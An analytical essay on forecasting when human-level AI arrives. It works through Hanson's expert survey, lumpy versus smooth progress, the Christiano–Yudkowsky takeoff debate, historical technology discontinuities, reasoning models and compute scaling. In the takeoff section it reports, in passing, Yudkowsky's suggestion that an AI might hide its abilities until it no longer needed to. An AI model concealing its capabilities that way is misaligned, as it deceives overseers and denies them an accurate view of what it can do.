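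Lumpiness matters to Hanson because it affects the chance of an early surprise. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, the chance is half a percent a year (the figure he gave AI Impacts), or about 22% over fifty years. If it needs four such discoveries in sequence, each taking fifty years on average, the chance of getting all four within fifty years is about 2%. If it needs a hundred small discoveries, that chance is practically zero, and the total time will probably be between about 180 and 220 years.

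All of these figures assume the 200 years. Small gains make an arrival date easier to predict if the remaining distance and the speed are known, but they don't make the distance long. METR's time horizons have also grown in fairly modest steps, and their trend reaches month-long tasks in 2029. Hanson's forecast runs to centuries because of what experts told him about the remaining distance.

### From a few percent to several centuries

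In 2012, at a conference on uncertainty in AI, Hanson reflected on how the field had changed since he worked in it. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a system that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 26.7% of its sentences true and thought 7.9% described an important event in the video. Hanson guessed that in twenty years the field had come 5–10% of the way from where it began to human-level ability, at least in the work on probability that he knew best, and without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed.

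Over the next five years he put the same question to experts he met at conferences, talks and workshops, and added their answers to the post. The last column below assumes the pace stays constant.

| Asked | Expert | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Robin Hanson | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
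| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
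| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
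| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can follow | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

The calculation is a single division. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years, and 20 of those have already passed:

years left = 20/f − 20

For 5%, that is 400 − 20 = 380 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied this method to about 15 of Hanson's experts and got a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392, the same year that a 5% answer given in 2012 implies. Hanson's own median of 2150 is earlier than even a 10% answer in 2012 would imply, so he evidently treats the division as a rough guide.

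AI Impacts had to assume that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This assumption greatly affects the forecast because the answers for different subfields are so far apart. If human-level AI required human ability in every subfield, it would be nearly 4,000 years away, based on the estimate for producing good explanations. But Faltings and Kautz both thought computers had reached human level twenty years earlier in constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding choices that meet a set of conditions.

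Hanson asked experts about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, he reasoned, they could look back, pick out whatever had gone well and call that the field. But this rule leaves out any approach that became its own field during those twenty years. AI Impacts notes that some of the most important subfields might not exist yet.

The claim that progress was not accelerating fits the answers from 2012 much better than the later ones. From July 2015 on, every expert who commented on the pace reported a recent acceleration. An older tally, AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, found only one respondent who had seen any. In the later AI Impacts count, four saw progress speeding up, three saw it holding steady and two saw it slowing. Hanson himself thought progress had slowed over the past thirty years because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had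 been such a big advance, which is in tension with his view that large single advances matter little.

### Five percent of what?

A percentage of the distance to human ability is meaningful only on a scale with a known end, and Hanson's division works only if progress along that scale is the same each year. The result depends heavily on the scale, as METR's data show. In the six years from GPT-2 to o3, the 50% time horizon covered about 1% of the distance to METR's one-month threshold measured in hours, but 64% measured in doublings (11.7 out of 18.2). Hanson's method would therefore put the threshold more than 500 years away using hours, and about three and a half years away using doublings.

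Nobody knows which kind of scale Hanson's experts had in mind. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* offers several explanations for why researchers' forecasts conflict with their reports of past progress. One is that researchers expect the fraction of the distance covered to grow exponentially but don't call steady exponential growth "acceleration". An expert could then answer "5%, no acceleration" and still expect human-level AI within a lifetime.

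The table below keeps the fraction scale but lets yearly progress grow. It starts from the same answers, 5% or 10% in the first twenty years.

| Progress per year doubles every | Second decade's progress, relative to the first | Years left after 5% | Years left after 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (constant) | 1 | 380 | 180 |
| 20 years | 1.4 | 68 | 49 |
| 10 years | 2 | 39 | 30 |
| 5 years | 4 | 21 | 16 |

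An expert would surely notice if the second decade had brought four times as much progress as the first, but could easily miss a ratio of 1.4 on such a vague scale. If progress kept growing by that ratio each decade, the wait would fall from 380 years to 68. An unnoticed slowdown would lengthen the wait, and two of Hanson's experts did report slowing. So even if every expert judged the past correctly, his figures are compatible with waits of anywhere from several decades to many centuries.

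### Which experts to ask

Hanson's sample is small and informal. In a review of AI forecasts last updated in 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy listed "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of survey participants not selected by objective criteria. Hanson also didn't ask everyone the same questions about pace, or at least didn't record everyone's answers.

In 2016 AI Impacts ran a larger survey, which asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the remaining distance to human level that area had covered in that time. Applying the same division to 107 responses gives a median of 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's group. Two thirds of the respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating.

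When AI Impacts showed him the comparison in February 2020, Hanson pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. He suggested that AI Impacts check whether experience made a difference, and it did.

| Time in the field | Respondents in 2016 survey | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

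AI Impacts suggests two explanations. Progress may have been faster recently, so newcomers saw only the fast period while veterans averaged it with the slower years before. Or newcomers may overestimate the importance of recent advances. The newcomers' figure is the better guide to the future if the fast period is real and continues, but the veterans' is better if newcomers are overrating it. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and the 142-year figure comes from only eight people. Even that figure is well under half of the 372 years from Hanson's group. Part of the remaining gap may come from the choice of fields, since Hanson included areas such as analogical reasoning that the machine-learning survey didn't cover.

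Hanson also prefers his question to a direct one about dates because of construal-level theory, a psychological account of how people think differently about distant, abstract things and about concrete ones close at hand. He argues that researchers think abstractly and neglect the messy details when asked when AI will reach human level, but remember what still doesn't work when asked about problems they have worked on for twenty years. As evidence that direct forecasts are unreliable, he told AI Impacts that people give later dates, by something like a factor of two, for when most people will lose their jobs than for when computers will be able to do most things.

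Respondents to the 2016 survey also forecast the date directly, so the two methods can be compared. Their median direct forecast was 2056, 40 years away. Extrapolating from their estimates of past progress also gives a median of 2056. So for this group, the question Hanson considers more reliable didn't produce a later date. The exact match is partly luck, since other wordings gave less consistent answers, but it suggests that Hanson's figures differ from other people's more because of whom he asked than how he asked.

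### Language models and the share of jobs

Hanson added his last answer in September 2017, before the release of GPT-2, the earliest system in METR's series. His language experts were among the more optimistic, but at a constant pace, Cardie's 20% puts human-level language processing in 2093 and Kautz's 10% puts it in 2196. Peter Norvig, another AI researcher, told Hanson in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that deeper question answering had a long way to go. Language models now answer such questions routinely, and OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that take its staff two to four hours. People can dispute whether this is human-level language ability, but 2093 looks much too late for most of what the field was trying to do in 2013. Success with language is much weaker evidence about progress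 in robotic grasping.

Language models also weaken the assumption that each subfield must reach human level separately, since the same model can translate, answer questions and write code. One explanation AI Impacts considers is that researchers expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce AI with the full range of human skills, and language modelling is an obvious candidate.

Hanson may still be right about the nature of intelligence. A language model may well contain a huge number of specialised skills, as he would predict. But its developers didn't have to discover those skills one at a time, because training on large amounts of text produced many of them together. Intelligence could therefore have 100,000 parts without requiring 100,000 separate human discoveries, and the history of human discoveries would be a poor guide to how long it takes to build.

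In the 2019 interview, Hanson himself put a condition on his method, saying that past experience is relevant only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay broadly similar. He saw no sign of a change at that time. He recalled that researchers in the 1960s had thought a machine able to play chess could do anything, and said people were making the same mistake about AlphaGo.

He made a similar argument after ChatGPT's release, in the Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk Again* (2023). He wrote that impressive demonstrations had set off a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, and that the fears of rapid, complete automation had proved wrong each time. This is a fair warning against judging progress by demonstrations, but it is weaker evidence about the current boom, because even a boom that succeeded would have been preceded by false alarms.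 In a note added to the post, he also considered the claim that models trained to predict the next word could match or exceed people, given enough data and hardware. He argued that this would not be enough for foom, the runaway growth of a single system, because such a system would also have to be very good at designing and testing new AI architectures. METR and the AI companies are now trying to measure that ability. His argument is only about foom, so it leaves open when human-level AI will arrive.

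In the 2024 debate, Hanson said that he cares most about the percentage of jobs that AI can do more cheaply than people. In his piece for TheBlaze, he wrote that AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. Job data have an advantage over test scores because they already include all the difficulties of real work, so nobody has to guess how much of the economy an AI with a given time horizon could take over.

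Shapira objected that jobs are slow to reflect what AI can do. Self-driving cars were handling more and more situations, he said, though they might not yet have replaced many drivers. He preferred to track how many areas AI had entered and how good it was in each. His point matters for forecasting because employers may take years to adopt a system after it works. AI 2027 also predicts a different event, an AI that does all of a company's coding, which could happen while the share of jobs automated across the economy hardly changed.

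AI's share of work would also be low and rise slowly early in exponential growth. Suppose AI does 0.1% of all work and its share doubles every year. After five years the share is 3.2%. An observer who extended those five years as a straight line would expect full automation to take another 156 years, but with continued doubling it would take about five. Hanson's low reading is consistent with both forecasts. Measuring the growth rate of the share over several years would help distinguish them.

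Hanson replied to Shapira that someone who tracks what he cares about is less likely to miss it. He noted that past accelerations were visible as they happened, and said the next would take about five years rather than a weekend. This is a good reason to watch job data for confirmation, but a weaker reason to expect a century's wait, because the share could stay low and then rise with little warning.

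### Slow to arrive, fast afterwards

Hanson expects a long wait for human-level AI, but much faster economic growth once it arrives. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias in 2023 that, if past trends continue, the economy will probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster. He thinks the most likely cause is an economy dominated by AI.

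The forecast comes from a long view of history in which growth is roughly exponential for long periods and then jumps to a much faster rate. Hanson counts three such jumps, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Between jumps, growth is steady because individual innovations are tiny compared with the economy. To support a much faster future rate, he says that a fully automated factory could double itself in a few months. Human workers can't multiply that fast, but AI workers that are as cheap to rent as people might.

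Hanson wrote in TheBlaze that the world would then change more in five years than in the previous three hundred. Twenty doublings take 300 years at a rate of one every fifteen years, but only five years at a rate of one every three months.

Hanson's views are consistent because the expert estimates concern how long it takes to build AI that can replace human workers, while the growth forecast concerns what happens when such AI is in wide use. Both allow many companies to advance together, so he still rejects foom. He concedes that each of the three great jumps probably came from a single innovation, but adds that these were the biggest innovations in human history and that large parts of the world grew together each time.

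Hanson has also considered that he might be wrong about the speed of automation. His Overcoming Bias post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* proposes that workers buy assets that pay out only if most jobs disappear quickly. He suggests they could pay out if the labour force participation rate fell from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. Investors who thought this unlikely would take the other side.

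In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), Shapira questioned the growth forecast, asking by what rule Hanson decides when to extend a historical trend. To predict whether a huge nuclear bomb on New York would kill all of humanity, he argues, one would study the blast and its consequences, not the usual length of economic transitions. Shapira thinks AI calls for the same kind of causal reasoning. In an unsigned comment under the essay, someone who appears to be Hanson replies that Shapira offers no other basis for estimating the rates and appeals only to uncertainty. The reply has some force, since a causal argument that AI *could* grow explosively doesn't supply a date. But three past jumps are very few cases for estimating the timing of a fourth.

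Hanson nearly granted this in the 2024 debate. When Shapira asked what his method would have predicted at the dawn of humanity, Hanson thought that an observer who noticed early culture could have foreseen faster growth in the long run, but might not have anticipated that it would come in separate steps. The next ten years are also part of "the next few centuries", and the history of growth gives no reason to think a jump is less likely in those years than in any later decade. To argue that it is less likely, Hanson has to rely on his experts' estimates and on the small share of jobs that AI has taken so far.

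## Lumpy progress and what it does to a forecast

Lumpiness is how unequal advances are in size. For example, two fields might each make a hundred advances in a decade and double their best result about twenty times. In the smooth field, every advance adds a fifth of a doubling. In the lumpy field, 99 advances add a tenth of a doubling each, and one adds ten doublings. Both fields have the same average speed, but about half of the lumpy field's progress comes from a single advance.

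An "advance" can be an invention, a rise in measured capability or an economic effect, and a jump in one needn't cause a jump in the others. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) gives examples. Penicillin was a famous invention, but it caused no sudden drop in US deaths from syphilis, partly because an older and much nastier drug already worked about as well on patients who took it. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, but it ran at a loss for years because it never filled its holds.

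When Hanson denies that progress is lumpy, including in his answer about AlphaGo Zero, he is mostly talking about inventions. Short-timeline forecasts extrapolate a measure of capability, which could still jump even if he is right about inventions.

### How small steps produce a sudden result

A long series of small inventions can produce a jump in capability if nothing works until the last one is in place. The first nuclear bomb is the standard example. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each split causes. Over 10,000 rounds, a burst of splitting shrinks to about one 22,000th of its original rate if the factor is 0.999, and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Engineers who raise the factor from 0.9 to 0.999 have made real progress, but the reaction still dies out. Raising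 the factor by another 0.002 makes the reaction grow exponentially.

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes this threshold from the jump in explosive power. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half to about twice as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and attributes its size to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The chain reaction explains why no weaker version came first. The AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano points out in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that designers can't make a nuclear bomb cheap by making it weak or unreliable.

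Even this jump didn't make explosive power cheaper at first. AI Impacts estimates that making a nuclear bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough, since the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. Christiano estimates that nuclear weapons took about four years to develop and another four to become much more cost-effective than conventional bombing. A commenter under *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* objects that mass production caused much of that delay, and that software can be mass-produced almost immediately once written. An AI that crossed a threshold could therefore spread much faster than the bomb did, though employers might still be slow to use it.

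Progress on one measure can also go unnoticed until another measure catches up. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner six years later, but early planes flew only hundreds of feet. Planes gradually became faster and flew further, and in 1919 one had the range to cross the Atlantic without stopping. It flew at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once.

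Intercontinental missiles had to cause a jump, because an unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace notes that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

AI could cross a threshold of this kind by becoming more reliable. Suppose a job has a hundred steps and fails if any step fails. An AI that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never finishes the job. At 99% per step, it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time.

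### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Christiano grants that nuclear weapons were an abrupt advance but expects AI to develop more continuously. He argued about this with Yudkowsky in blog posts and chat logs, which Scott Alexander pieced together in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds something impressive, somebody can usually build a slightly worse version that is also impressive. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains that this is because most technologies combine many small innovations and work fairly well without some of them. Early guns, for example, did more damage than crossbows but were slower and less accurate, and they improved over centuries.

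Competition strengthens his argument. When many companies can profit from a small improvement, one of them will probably make it, so easy gains don't accumulate until someone makes them all at once. Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubles in a single year. He still gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, or foom.

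Yudkowsky replies that a trend can be smooth and still not help anyone forecast what AI will be able to do. OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an older trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But as the blogger Gwern pointed out in the same discussion, nobody could have known beforehand how low perplexity had to fall before a model became useful. Christiano answers that Yudkowsky should name a measure he does care about, such as the number of jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. Christiano would predict gradual growth in that too.

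Christiano's offer is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than perplexity, yet Lifland and Jurkovic still disagreed widely about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs, so the ability could appear at almost any point on the line.

Yudkowsky supports his own case with technologies that appeared when somebody found a missing idea. He argues that the Wright brothers built the first plane that flew at all, rather than enlarging one that had almost flown. He also points to human evolution. Chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only humans developed mathematics and spacecraft.

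Christiano admits that the human example is awkward for him. He replies that chimpanzees gained little from being slightly better at science or technology, so natural selection had left large, easy improvements unused. Alexander compares this to a company that forgot to set up a sales department and goes from selling almost nothing to selling millions overnight once it has one. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for such improvements. Yudkowsky concedes that general ability should grow somewhat differently when developers aim for it, but doubts that anyone can infer from this that a nearly general AI with a tenth of the impact will come first. Christiano's reply seems to show that human evolution is a poor guide to AI, but it doesn't show that AI has no thresholds of its own.

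Yudkowsky thinks AI research may have a critical mass. He compares an AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 have completely different results. Christiano answers that AI mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander agrees with Christiano on this point. A uranium pile just below critical mass is useless as a bomb, but Alexander argues that a system doing two thirds of the work of AI research would still speed it up, much as interns do in a laboratory run by a brilliant professor.

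Economic effects could jump even if capability grew smoothly. Yudkowsky argues that regulators may keep useful AI off the market, as they can with self-driving cars, and that an AI might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. In either case, economic data would show little until very late.

The two found it hard to agree on a test because Yudkowsky also expects many trends to stay smooth until the decisive jump. A smooth record is therefore weak evidence against him. Alexander replies that after a long period of gradual progress, someone needs a specific reason to expect a huge jump soon. The history of other technologies gives some idea of how common such jumps are.

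### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure was rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If an invention now takes it to 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

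The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if they judged it to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. They found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events, including the six below, caused those 14.

| Event | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|
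| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

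On average, large robust jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but accounted for 14% of its total progress. By this measure, progress in these technologies was moderately lumpy, though most of it came from smaller steps or from jumps that the researchers considered less clear.

About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump. The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It estimates that about four of the 50 would meet AI Impacts' standard, and says that even four may be too many.

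These rates don't carry over easily to AI, because a fast-moving field needs an enormous jump to get ten years ahead. At three doublings a year, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billion-fold increase. If a new model raised the longest time horizon from 16 hours to a working year overnight, that would put it only a little over two years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts wouldn't count it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also excludes progress that only catches up with the trend after a pause. The earlier lumpy series (1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 64) therefore contains no discontinuity by this definition, because each jump only brings it back to its average pace.

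The study found no ten-year jump in either of the two AI trends it included. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, but the researchers had only two years of data from before that win. These results are evidence against ten-year jumps, but only weak evidence against the much smaller jumps that could upset a short-timeline forecast.

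A jump may also disappear when the researcher assumes a different curve, because progress that looks lumpy against an exponential trend may be smooth superexponential growth. AI Impacts measured 17 jumps in two series of Royal Navy ship sizes against linear or exponential trends. None of the 17 exceeds ten years when measured against a hyperbola, and the Great Eastern's jump shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13.

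Some of the results support Christiano's argument about competition. Grace found that trends in product features, such as ship size, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while trends in other measures had 0.7. The Great Eastern seems to have been built mainly because one celebrated engineer wanted it. Germany's First World War Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but it was meant to frighten Parisians and was a poor weapon. Few people were competing to increase ship size or shell altitude for its own sake. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be steadier on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements. Grace lists this as a question for further research.

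Jumps often came with a change in the growth rate. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The highest superconducting temperature, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. But a jump can also precede a long standstill. Nobody built anything taller than the great pyramids for nearly four thousand years. A forecaster who sees a jump in AI therefore needs to know what happened to the growth rate afterwards.

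### The reasoning models of late 2024

The best recent candidate for a jump in AI is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Christiano explains AlphaGo's jump by how little interest there was in AI at the time. By the time reasoning models arrived, several large companies were competing to build the best language model, so these models are a better test of his argument than AlphaGo.

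Epoch's index of AI capabilities did start rising faster that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon, but dates it to October.

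Models that came out in September can hardly explain a speed-up in April. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes this objection. It places the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning are on it. On this reading, the reasoning models continued a steady trend that was already under way.

The fitting method might also explain the early date. Suppose scores rise by 6 points a year until September, jump by 3.3 points, and then rise by 14 points a year. If an analyst fits a line that can change slope but not jump, the two segments meet in April, about five months before the jump. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its method looks for a single breakpoint and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

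Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared one straight line with seven other curves, including two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and tested how well it predicted the next six months. The two separate lines did best on three of four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The reasoning models had a one-off gain and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test doesn't settle which curve best describes progress.

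On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results, so progress elsewhere may have been steadier.

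Comparing two OpenAI models helps isolate the effect of reasoning. In April 2025, the company released GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, and two days later o3, which does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scores them at 137.4 and 146.8. The 9.4-point gap is about eight months of progress at the faster rate, so reasoning models were better, not just newer. But the gap may not come from one invention. Epoch notes that around the same time, developers also began to use more computing power for each answer and much more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results.

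By AI Impacts' measure, the jump was small. The best index score before the reasoning models was 132.3, for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, and OpenAI's o1 reached 142.3 in December. At 8 points a year, that 10-point gain would have taken 15 months. It took seven, so progress jumped ahead by eight months. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the margins of error on individual scores are several points wide.

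Since the reasoning models arrived, growth has stayed at about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, according to Epoch AI. If they had brought only a one-off gain, growth would have returned to its old pace. The evidence fits a modest step followed by faster growth better than it fits a large jump. That is roughly what Christiano's argument implies for such a competitive field, though the evidence can't rule out the later, larger jump that Yudkowsky expects.

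### Seven doublings in two jumps

To see how larger jumps would affect a predicted date, take the earlier example of a time horizon that must double seven times to grow from 16 hours to a working year. At three doublings a year, smooth progress takes 28 months. Now suppose the horizon grows only in jumps of 3.5 doublings, each an elevenfold increase, which arrive at random 0.857 times a year on average. The average pace is still three doublings a year, and two jumps are enough to reach the threshold.

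If jumps arrive at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of at least two within *t* years is

1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt)

The subtracted term is the chance of zero or one jump. With *r* = 0.857 and *t* = 1, the formula gives 21%. The table shows the results for this and other jump sizes, with waits in months.

| How progress comes | 10% chance by | Median | Mean | 90% chance by | Chance within a year |
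|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothly | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 0% |
| Seven jumps of 1 doubling | 16 | 27 | 28 | 42 | 3% |
| Two jumps of 3.5 doublings | 7 | 23 | 28 | 54 | 21% |
| One jump of 7 doublings | 3 | 19 | 28 | 64 | 35% |
| Two jumps of 3.5 doublings, half as often | 15 | 47 | 56 | 109 | 7% |

The first four rows have the same average pace and the same mean wait, but larger jumps make both very early and very late arrival more likely. Someone who rejects a smooth forecast because progress is lumpy should therefore take the chance of arrival within a year more seriously. The row with jumps of one doubling is probably closest to METR's record so far.

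These jumps land exactly on the threshold, which real ones rarely would. If progress comes in jumps of three doublings once a year, the horizon needs three jumps, so the mean wait is 36 months and the AI passes the threshold by two doublings. Overshooting in this way lengthens the average wait, but if the jumps are equal in size, the extra wait is always shorter than the average gap between them. Apart from that, lumpiness widens the forecast in both directions. It delays the average date only if the average rate of progress is also lower, as in the last row.

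Random jumps also create a gap between the most likely arrival date and the median. With two jumps of 3.5 doublings, the most likely arrival time is 14 months, but the median is 23 months. The AI 2027 forecasts have a similar gap. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and puts the median at around 2030 or 2031. Its reason is that surprises such as a war or strict regulation can delay AI more than a hardware breakthrough can speed it up. Such surprises lower the average rate of progress as well as making it lumpier.

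After a year with little progress, a forecaster who expects smooth growth should conclude that the forecast was wrong, but one who expects two random jumps should expect no jump in 42% of years. After such a year, the mean wait for both jumps is still 28 months, so the predicted date becomes a year later.

The greater danger is mistaking one jump for a lasting rate. Suppose a horizon normally doubles every seven months, but a single jump adds three extra doublings during the two years a forecaster studies. The horizon then doubles about 6.4 times in those two years, which looks like a doubling time of 3.7 months. At that pace the next seven doublings would take 26 months, but at the normal pace they would take 49.

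## Slow progress when inputs must keep growing

Even without a sudden jump, a growth rate can be temporary because its inputs have been growing too. AI companies have multiplied the computing power behind their best models every year since 2019, and time horizons have risen along with it. If time horizons depend on that growth, anyone who extends their trend is also predicting that companies will keep multiplying their computing power, and horizons will take longer to double once money, chips or electricity run short. Hanson also predicts slow progress, but he does so by extending past experience in a straight line.

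### What a fixed improvement costs

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, that relate a model's performance to the resources that went into training it. OpenAI researchers published the best-known ones in 2020. They measured performance by the loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting text, and found a power law:

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

Here C is the computing power used in training, or compute, and k is a constant. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, uses this example to argue that AI scaling is impressively predictable but very inefficient. Ord adds that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but don't improve the exponent.

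By the same formula, lowering the loss by 10% always takes 8.2 times as much compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the loss falls by 10% every 17 months, a very regular trend. But under the same scaling law, if a developer only adds a fixed amount each year, equal to the compute it has today, the next 10% reduction takes about seven years and the one after that another 59.

A small change in loss can still matter a lot to users. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Based on the power law alone, each step would lower the loss by only 19%, yet people noticed large differences in what the models could do.

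Returns to compute also look much better when measured by time horizon, in hours, than by loss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of compute. They estimate that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454, so it doubles with every 4.6-fold increase in compute. On these figures, 10,000 times as much compute lowers the loss by 37% and multiplies the time horizon by about 65. By either measure, a steady trend requires compute to grow exponentially.

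### Chess programs and computer chips

Other uses of computers show the same pattern. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields.

| Field | Gain from ten times as much computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points |
| Go | 246 rating points |
| Weather forecasting | Three-day forecasts better by a third of a degree |
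| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale |
| Oil exploration, at BP | Drilling success rate higher by 43 percentage points |

Each tenfold increase in computing power adds roughly the same amount to performance, so exponential growth produces linear gains. From 1957 to 2019 the computing power used by chess programs grew by about 38% a year, or tenfold every seven years, and their ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess performance, and between 49% and 94% across the five fields they studied. They warn that when chips stop getting cheaper, costs will rise exponentially for the same linear gains, and few buyers will want to pay.

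The percentages probably overstate the contribution of computing power. Algorithms improved over the same decades, so a regression on computing power alone attributes some of their effect to computing power. In 1996 the chess program Deep Blue ran on a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Thompson and colleagues mention a later finding that a modern program on a single 1994-era machine would have matched world champion Garry Kasparov.

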